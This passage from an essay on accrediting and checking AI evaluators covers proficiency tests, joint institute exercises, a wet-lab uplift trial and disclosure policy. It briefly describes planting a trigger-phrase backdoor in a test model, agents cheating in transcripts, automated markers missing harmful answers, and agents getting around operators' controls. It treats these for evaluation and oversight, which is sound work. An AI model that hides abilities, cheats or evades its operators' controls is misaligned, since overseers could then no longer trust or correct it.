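By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2 is a warning, and a score above 3 or below −3 should be investigated. If competent evaluators' results follow a bell curve with the accepted spread, only about three in 1,000 would score that far out. The investigation might find that this evaluator accepted rounded totals, or that she tested a newer version of the model.

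She might also have been lucky. If the model has a 62% chance of totalling a folder correctly and each evaluator runs only 50 attempts, about 19% of evaluators who make no mistakes will still miss the reference value by at least 9 points. With 1,000 attempts, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The organiser therefore has to require enough attempts or accept a wider spread of results.

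A high score can also reflect skill. If the evaluator built a better harness, 71% may be closer to the model's ceiling than the reference value is. The z-score therefore suits tests in which everyone must use the same harness and marking rule, and skill at elicitation needs a different check. For example, the organiser could train a model to fail most folders unless its instructions contain a certain phrase. The organiser would know that the model can total 90%, and could measure how close each evaluator got without being told the phrase. An evaluator who stayed at 20% would have weak grounds for claiming that another model lacks a dangerous ability. But one who reached 90% could still miss an ability that a real model hides in some other way.

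Evaluators may take more care than usual when they know they are being tested. A developer could help hide the test by supplying the test model under an ordinary name, as part of a normal job.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint exercises, which are the closest that AI has come to a comparison between laboratories. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published records of all three. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of these in 14 languages and found that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

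The second exercise, in February 2025, had a strand on hacking and a larger one on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain checked whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 worked in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Another model marked the answers as acceptable or not, and people who knew each language marked them again.

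The automated marker disagreed with human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automated marker detected only the warning. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but that the password was not "Delta012", and the automated marker passed this answer.

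The Japanese institute's figures for 400 answers from each model show how misleading an overall rate of agreement can be.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the automated marker | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed | 40 (49%) | 19 (63%) |
| Acceptable answers that the marker rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement across all 400 answers | 10% | 4.75% |

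The marker missed nearly two-thirds of the second model's bad answers, even though it seems better on that model because it disagreed with people less than 5% of the time. A marker that accepted every answer without reading it would have disagreed with people on only 7.5% of that model's answers.

The people who marked the answers also disagreed with each other. French and English annotators read similar descriptions of how someone might disable copyright protection, and only the French one thought the details were specific enough to use. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt about infringing it did not test for anything illegal. The annotators could also see the automated marks, which may have influenced their own marks and hidden some of the disagreement.

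The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same nine members took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This time the organisers kept the automated marks apart from the annotators' main sheet. Depending on the language, people disagreed with one automated marker on 15% to 36% of tasks and with the other on 23% to 41%. The models and tasks had changed since February, so the rise in disagreement doesn't show that the markers got worse.

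Some of the disagreement was about what the task was. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, the markers treated the request as harmless. In other cases an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent for starting, while some of the markers passed it because it hadn't finished. The annotators also didn't always agree on whether a request was harmful, such as a request to send a doctor personal data without removing the names.

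Britain led the hacking strand, in which the British, European and Australian institutes ran two open models on 119 tasks. The institutes started from the same settings, then each varied different ones. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

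These results can help an organiser decide which settings to fix in a proficiency test. But the exercise wasn't a proficiency test, because Seah and colleagues set out to study the methods and not the institutes. If two institutes changed different settings and got different results, nobody could tell whether the settings or the staff were responsible. Australia and Japan came closer to a proper comparison in the second exercise, when they reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests with Singapore's settings on slightly different computing set-ups. To check competence, every institute would have to run the same test on the same model without seeing the others' results, and the organiser would publish a score for each.

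### Who designed the joint tests and who ran them

Taking part in a joint test doesn't show that an institute could run one. Adan and colleagues distinguished authority over design (who decides what to test and how to mark it) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computing power, data, money and access to models). They then recorded what each institute did.

| Institute | Ran models | Designed new parts or led | Led | Exercises with a recorded role |
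|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| European Union | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the second, its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would need, and helped analyse the hacking results. Both reports list Kenyan staff as co-authors. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the markers followed Singapore's guides and framework. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya has no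 record of running models.

National wealth doesn't fully explain this, since Canada has no record of running models either. The reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Adan and colleagues also can't tell from documents whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

The automated markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Because of how the work was divided, Kenya's staff had little control over the marker, though they were well placed to notice its mistakes in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues propose that in future exercises each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including its marking, and receive computing power and access to models directly. Participants could also publish separately and keep using the tools they had helped to build. These changes would make the exercises fairer and give each institute a chance to show that it can carry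 out a whole evaluation.

### AEF-1

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, the best-known standard for outside evaluations of AI. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The left-hand column below gives Adan and colleagues' summary of these conditions, and the other two columns apply each condition to the receipts test.

| Condition | What the evaluator can do | What could still go wrong |
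|---|---|---|
| Access to the model: open-ended queries at least, and ideally its internal workings | Send any folder she likes, not just those on an approved list | She doesn't think of sending faded receipts |
| Enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests | Rerun the test after repairing her harness | She never notices that the harness is broken |
| Enough time for a thorough assessment | Follow up odd results before the model's release | She spends the time on the wrong question |
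| Control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | Count refusals as failures, whatever the developer prefers | Her marking rule is a bad one |
| Openness about methods | Show readers how she reached her figure | Few readers are able to spot the mistake |

AEF-1 describes the circumstances in which an evaluator worked. It doesn't certify her skill, her result or the safety of the model, so an evaluation that meets all five conditions can still be incompetent. It also applies to only one evaluation at a time. An organisation that had enough access and computing power in March may have neither in September, when the developer releases the next model.

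Meeting the conditions is still worthwhile but seems to be uncommon. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight evaluations by African teams they looked at documented all of the conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. They also object that the organisations that drafted standards such as AEF-1 mostly had the resources to meet them already. A central body could partly address this objection by lending computing power to small teams.

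### A small field with similar views

The people who write the rules for evaluators are often evaluators themselves. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, the first-named author of AEF-1, also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing. Transluce has since signed one of OpenAI's agreements for embedded assessments. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence helps businesses evaluate AI, is one of the experts in Fathom's article and a co-author of Kalkar and colleagues' paper on verification bodies. This is not improper, since a new field has few other people to ask, but the standards may omit problems that these people all overlook.

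Shared habits also weaken repetition by a second team. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of missing an ability that a model really has. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of the time. If both teams learned from the same people and use the same harness, the second might miss it in 80% of the cases where the first did. The chance that both miss it is then

0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

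which is not much better than relying on one team. A central body should therefore pick a second team with a different background, or at least have it build its own harness.

Holding similar views also affects which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for verification bodies concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and say little about everyday uses, such as screening job applicants. They fear that an ideology, as well as the industry, could capture these bodies. Evaluators who have worked for a developer may also share its priorities. Cooling-off periods might help, and Brundage and colleagues recommend them for people moving in either direction between developers and evaluators.

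### Skills, and how newcomers could prove them

An evaluation team needs engineers who can build a harness and notice when it breaks, a statistician who knows how much of a result could be luck, and someone who knows the subject. For the receipts model, that would be a bookkeeper, who would see at once that a total is wrong because the model counted a tip twice. The joint exercises show that the subject can include a language and a country's laws.

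Teams also need what auditors call professional scepticism, the habit of asking for evidence and standing behind a written opinion. According to Fathom, people with this training and people who know how AI systems fail mostly belong to separate communities. One team will rarely have every skill, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators subcontract or form consortia. The accreditor would then have to check the combined team, and recheck it if an important member left.

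A newcomer with these skills may still struggle to get work if clients choose by reputation. Forum AI, which turns experts' standards into automated checks, defends choosing well-known people. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to pressure because their names are at stake. This is a reasonable point about independence, but it gives little reason to think these experts are skilled at testing AI, and choosing this way disadvantages anyone who hasn't had decades to build a reputation.

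Proficiency tests would give new evaluators another way to show they are competent. A central body could send the same open model and tasks to anyone who applied, score their reports with the names removed, and publish the scores of those who did well. It should use several rounds, since one good result may be luck. Applicants could start with automated tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes these as probably among the first tests that new evaluators will run.

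This need not be expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of high-end processor time to study how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise two African languages. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects and rated only two, including this one, as highly independent. Testing a frontier agent costs far more, so a newcomer who passed the cheaper rounds would need money and a developer's cooperation to go further. She could get experience by joining an established team on a real assessment, where others could check her work.

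### Would accreditation come too early?

One objection to accrediting AI evaluators now is that nobody yet knows the best way to test AI. An accreditor might approve current methods, and evaluators would then keep using them to protect their accreditation, even after better ones appeared. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the industry.

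The danger is greatest with agents. Fathom quotes Brown as saying that agents are very difficult to test repeatably because they can meet so many different situations. Chowdhury says that on every job she has to work out with the client what a good result would be. A compulsory method for testing agents would probably be out of date within a year or two.

An accreditor can assess evaluators without choosing a method for them. It can check whether an evaluator set her marking rule before the test, kept the transcripts, reported failed runs and had a second person mark a sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already advises evaluators to compare automated marks with human marks on a representative sample, and to record every change they make to a test along with its effect. AISI expects agreement on such practices to make evaluations easier to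 compare. An accreditor could verify these practices from an evaluator's files, whichever benchmark she used.

It can also measure how often she makes mistakes. Suppose the accreditor gives her 100 transcripts of agents at work and knows that 20 of them contain cheating. She flags 18, of which 16 really do. Her detection rate *s* is 16/20, or 80%, and her false alarm rate *f* is 2/80, or 2.5%. If she later reports that a model cheated in a share *r* of its attempts, a reader can estimate the true share as

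t = (r − f)/(s − f)

If she reports 40%, the estimate is 0.375/0.775, or about 48%. With only 20 cases of cheating in the test, her detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so a real test would need many more cases.

The correction works only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. A new model may cheat in ways that no one has thought to plant, so the accreditor has to keep adding cases from recent evaluations. No one can calculate an error rate when people disagree about the correct answer, as they did over the personal data for the doctor. For such tasks, the accreditor can check only that the evaluator stated her rule in advance and applied it consistently.

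The objection is therefore a good reason to limit accreditation to narrow kinds of work and short periods, but not to delay it. Accreditation could start with automated tests that have clear answers. For tests of agents, the accreditor could begin by checking how evaluators keep records and detect cheating, and let them choose their own harnesses. If accreditation lasted only a year and renewal required a new proficiency test on current models, evaluators who had mastered only last year's methods would lose their accreditation.

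## From test results to a published finding

A competent evaluator can still mislead people if she words her findings badly. Readers rarely see the raw data, so she has to explain her reasoning: the exact claim, the tests that bear on it, how those tests differ from the real world, what experts think of those differences, how strong the conclusion is, and what would overturn it. A 2025 biology trial shows how easily readers could draw the wrong conclusion without this explanation.

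### A claim about novices and viruses

Biosecurity specialists worry that AI could help people with no scientific training make a dangerous virus. A testable version of this worry is that novices with AI models complete the necessary laboratory work more often than novices with only the internet.

Computer-based tests suggested that they would. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 novices working at computers, also found that AI helped them substantially. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) But answering questions about an experiment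 doesn't show that someone can carry it out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other had only the internet. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

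Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence for making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's summary of its trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
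| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

### Two misleading headlines

The trial was too small to show that AI had no effect, so a newspaper headline such as "AI gives novices no help in the laboratory" would overstate the results. Fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%.

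Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

Another newspaper could report that "AI may more than double novices' success", based on the upper end of a range that Hong and colleagues estimated after the trial. They combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so the many successes at growing cells help to estimate the effect on tasks that few people completed. The model predicts that AI would make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at another task of this type, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

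This headline gives only the top of the range. At the bottom, AI makes novices about a quarter less likely to succeed. The estimate is also for a typical task, not the whole sequence, and Hong and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. Other evidence also suggests that AI helps, since at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. But people who reach a late step must have completed the earlier ones, so these are not 21 independent results.

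Whether the trial found "no large effect" depends on what counts as large. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. That rise would bring the completion rate to about 22%, or 3.3 times the rate without AI. The trial's interval excludes an increase that large but includes a doubling, so the trial is reasonable evidence against a 15-point rise but insufficient evidence about a doubling.

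An evaluator should choose such a threshold before seeing the data. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from the French government's institute to ask at the start what decision the work will inform and which results would change it.

### From the laboratory to the world

In some ways, the trial was easier than a real attacker's work would be. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. The DNA task was simpler than most real ones, and the virus they produced is generally considered easier to make than influenza.

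Other features of the trial made the work harder. Participants could not spend more than 156 hours on it, study at home or ask other people for help, but an attacker could. An attacker could also become better at using AI than the trial's AI group, 40% of whom never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. METR's post concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world, and Hong and colleagues warn against using theirs as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

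Experts can estimate how much these differences matter. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median respondent expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists expected 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, expecting 8% and 16%.

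The respondents also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median would be 0.7%, so a fivefold advantage in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk. Most of these experts had just overestimated what AI would do in the trial. Their estimates of its effect on the world deserve even less trust, so an evaluator should publish them separately from the measurement.

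The reason for a result also affects how far it applies. If novices failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked whether this was the reason by reading participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right DNA fragments, but many of them had requested several fragments and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, not 21% (12 of 56).

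People who chose correctly may also have been more careful with their hands, so 41% may be too high for the rest of the group. But bad advice from the models was apparently a larger obstacle than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which makes the trial a poor guide to what those models can do.

### A finding that covers both results

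An evaluator could publish the following:

> In a trial between June and August 2025, novices with leading AI models did not complete three core virus-making tasks more often than novices with only the internet (4 of 77 against 5 of 76). The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled or halved the completion rate, but a rise of 15 percentage points is unlikely. An unplanned analysis of all five tasks suggests that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), but confidence in this estimate is low because it comes from one trial. The finding applies to novices using mid-2025 models in an equipped laboratory, not to later models, trained biologists or the work of obtaining materials. A larger trial or a repeat with newer models could overturn it.

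This wording is longer than either headline, but most of the extra words prevent a particular mistake. Without "mid-2025", for instance, a minister might cite the finding in a decision about a model released a year later.

### Scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. So do American intelligence agencies, under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Some words appear in both vocabularies with different meanings.

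| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

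The 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task would be "likely" for the IPCC and "very likely" for an intelligence analyst.

Both systems treat confidence as separate from likelihood. Suppose one evaluator has run the receipts test 10,000 times and another has run it five times, and both put the chance of success at 60%. The first evaluator has much better grounds for that estimate. The IPCC rates confidence on a five-point scale, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Its guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for findings held with at least high confidence. Under that rule, the trial's 1.42 would get a confidence level but no likelihood term.

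ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Someone who reads "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can easily remember only "high" and "attack". ICD 203 also directs analysts to explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, which developments would change their level of uncertainty.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies more on ordinary prose. It describes the evidence for each risk, the gaps in that evidence and the disagreements among experts. This suits a field in which many questions lack enough data for a percentage. But two readers of the same paragraph can form quite different ideas of how likely something is.

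Even people who write a report together may disagree about what its words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues, who had approved the wording, what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

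Publishing a scale that defines probability words doesn't fully prevent misreading, since few readers look it up. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Participants tended to read the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they were more accurate when the sentence included the numbers. A finding about AI should therefore give the number beside the word, and state the confidence and the reason for it in a separate sentence.

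### Dissent and insufficient evidence

Members of an evaluation team may still disagree about what the evidence shows after pooling their estimates. A useful published dissent includes the dissenter's own probability, her reason and what would change her mind. For example, a reviewer of the biology trial might argue that novices are the wrong people to study because a trained biologist is more likely to succeed with AI's help. She could add that she would change her mind if a trial showed that trained biologists gained nothing from AI. Funders would then also know which study to pay for next, although METR warns in its post that trials with experts will be much harder to run.

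The company's objections belong in a separate part of the record because the company has a stake in the result. Kalkar and colleagues would give it a defined chance to dispute the findings or fix the problem, and the evaluator would then retest. A panel that took no part in the original evaluation would consider technical disputes, and the record would show any that remained unresolved.

Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid outcome. Otherwise a company could withhold records that might show a dangerous capability and then announce that the evaluator had found none. The evaluator should say whether the evidence was insufficient because the company refused access, the test was too small or no good test exists, since each problem needs a different remedy. More participants would help with the biology trial, for example, but wouldn't help if a company had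 refused access.

### Corrections and expiry dates

When new evidence changes a finding, the evaluator should keep the old version online and add a dated note about what has changed. For the biology trial, the note might be:

> 6 November 2026: A reanalysis found that 29 participants with AI, not 56, used a workable combination of DNA fragments and method. The completion rates have not changed. Bad advice from the models now appears to explain more of the failures, so the result is weaker evidence about newer models.

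A finding can also become outdated without anyone making a mistake. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR's post, and METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The last session was on 22 August 2025. If findings expired six months after the last session, this one would have expired on 22 February 2026, four days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper.

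More frequent trials are possible, but they need skilled staff. The first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so it would be cheap to let participants in a later trial use additional models. Standard methods are still on the way too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide for public comment only in November. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

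An expired finding is still useful as a baseline, but nobody should cite it as evidence that a current model is safe. If 20% of novices with AI complete the same tasks in a later trial, researchers can compare that with the figure of about 5% from 2025. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecast for a 2026 repeat was 7%. The evaluator could also have the finding expire early if a specific event occurs, such as the release of a model that no longer gives the bad advice found in the transcripts.

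Governments and companies need a rule for what to do after a finding expires and before a new one replaces it. METR argues in a post that waiting a few months may be tolerable if the company can still tighten the model's safeguards and misuse is unlikely. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that anyone can download, because the company can't recall it.

### Who receives which details

Kalkar and colleagues propose several levels of disclosure. The right-hand column below shows how they would apply to the biology trial if it were an official evaluation.

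| Audience | What they would receive | Example from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The company and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report and record, including confidential material | Conversations with the models, laboratory notebooks and the models' specific mistakes |
| A panel or arbitrator settling a dispute | The parts relevant to the dispute | Records of which DNA fragments each person used |
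| A business that uses the model | Findings about its own use, without the developer's secrets | How reliably the model advises untrained laboratory staff |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results combined across evaluations | Completion rates without AI, which help others plan trials of the right size |
| The public | A structured statement of the scope, result and limits | The drafted finding above |

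A regulator or court would also receive the full record if the company had to correct something.

The main argument for withholding details is that they could help an attacker. Transcripts of successful attempts would show which questions get useful answers from a model, and a list of its mistakes would show which advice to ignore. AISI's article describes the Canadian institute's position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold material such as sensitive biological or hacking datasets and ways around a model's safeguards.

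But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the count of 56 only because they had access to the trial's transcripts and notebooks. A reader with only the published percentages could not have noticed the problem. Companies that make DNA to order, and others who could block an attack, may need to know which steps have become easier. A developer can also keep an embarrassing result out of the report by calling it dangerous.

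People with no stake in the result should decide whether to publish an official evaluation. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Nothing suggests that this affected what the team published.

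The evaluator can publish how many people succeeded, how uncertain the estimate is and which models they used, while withholding instructions and transcripts. The public needs those facts most, and they would give an attacker little practical help. She can also state what type of material she has withheld and why, and let independent specialists with security clearance check whether it supports her conclusion. If they disagree with her, the public statement should include their disagreement.

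## Government institutes, licensed verifiers and an industry-funded body compared

An institution that tests AI models has to employ testers, protect the secrets they learn and decide what to publish. A government institute does this with public money and its own staff. A licensed verifier, or independent verification organisation, is a private body that a state approves to check AI systems against set criteria. An industry-funded body would test models from all the large developers at their expense, under a public agency's supervision.

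Britain, the United States and the European Union have government institutes, and several American states have passed laws on verifiers. The industry-funded body is still a proposal.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the British government but has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it tests by agreement with developers. It publishes results for named models in useful detail. For its simulated attack on a company's network, for example, it reported how many of Claude Mythos Preview's ten attempts succeeded and how far the average attempt got. It also had a leading role in all three of the international network's joint tests.

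AISI is well funded for this small field. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI has roughly $80 million a year. The 2025 biology trial with novices cost $1.9 million, which would be 19% of the American centre's annual budget and about 2% of AISI's.

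AISI is publicly funded, so it can pay its staff even if a developer dislikes its findings. That funding doesn't protect AISI's access, though, because a developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time.

### The American centre

The American centre is part of the standards agency NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

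Like AISI, the centre tests American models by agreement. NIST (2026) outlined the terms in a March presentation. Developers that sign a memorandum of understanding give the centre privileged access to models before and after release. They also waive their terms of service so that the centre's staff can try to break the safeguards. The centre shares the results in confidence to help improve safeguards and testing methods. It signed further agreements with developers in May and has reported more than 40 evaluations.

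Few outside evaluators have contacts like the centre's. It chairs a taskforce on national security risks that includes the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. It can also use private benchmarks through separate agreements with METR, RAND, SecureBio and others.

The public sees only part of this work. The latest model evaluation on NIST's list of the centre's publications, from April 2026, covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. An earlier one covers several other DeepSeek models. The White House's 2025 action plan calls for published evaluations of Chinese models, while the centre's agreements with American developers provide for confidential sharing. The published evaluations are therefore a poor sample of what the centre knows. Britain may be a better source for a government's view of how well American models can hack.

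### Has the American centre stopped publishing?

On 8 November 2026, AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two anonymous former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

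The centre has not stopped publishing altogether. In October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. These deal with AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. On 24 November, after AP's story, NIST announced the centre's draft guide to studies of uplift and invited comments until 22 February. (NIST published another report on AI incidents that month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), but it came from the agency's cybersecurity programme.)

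The centre seems to have stopped publishing reports on particular models. Members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and NIST lists no model evaluation after April. AP's word "research" is therefore too broad if it includes guidance. But a hospital or a minister can't learn what any model can do from guidance on how to run an uplift study.

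Some results still reach the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI published the benchmark in October after testing about 30 models. The models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. These findings are useful, but they came 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025.

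AP quotes critics who fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Two anonymous accounts are weak evidence of how the arrangement works. Still, if the centre publishes no reports on models, outsiders cannot detect interference. AP contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards.

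### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and get access to its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

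A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum would be $600 million. Neither AISI nor the American centre can impose a similar penalty.

The Office can test a model only to check whether it complies with the law when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. These powers are too new to have much of a record, and the Office needs staff who can use them. In the network's joint tests, the EU ran models in one exercise and didn't lead any.

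### Laws on licensed verifiers

A state that can't hire enough testers can license private ones. Kalkar and colleagues compared American laws and bills on such licensing as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Who must be examined | By whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody | Verifiers designated by the state's Government Operations Agency | Designation by 2028 |
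| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody, but AI auditors must register | Not applicable | Registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Nobody; companies can volunteer their systems | Up to five verifiers approved by the state | Pilot scheme |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year | Auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" | 2028 |
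| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Nobody | Verifiers licensed by the state's attorney general | Not yet law |
| Great American AI Act | Draft for discussion, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | Verifiers licensed mainly by the American centre | Not yet law |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce | Not yet law |

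Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether verifiers would be useful.

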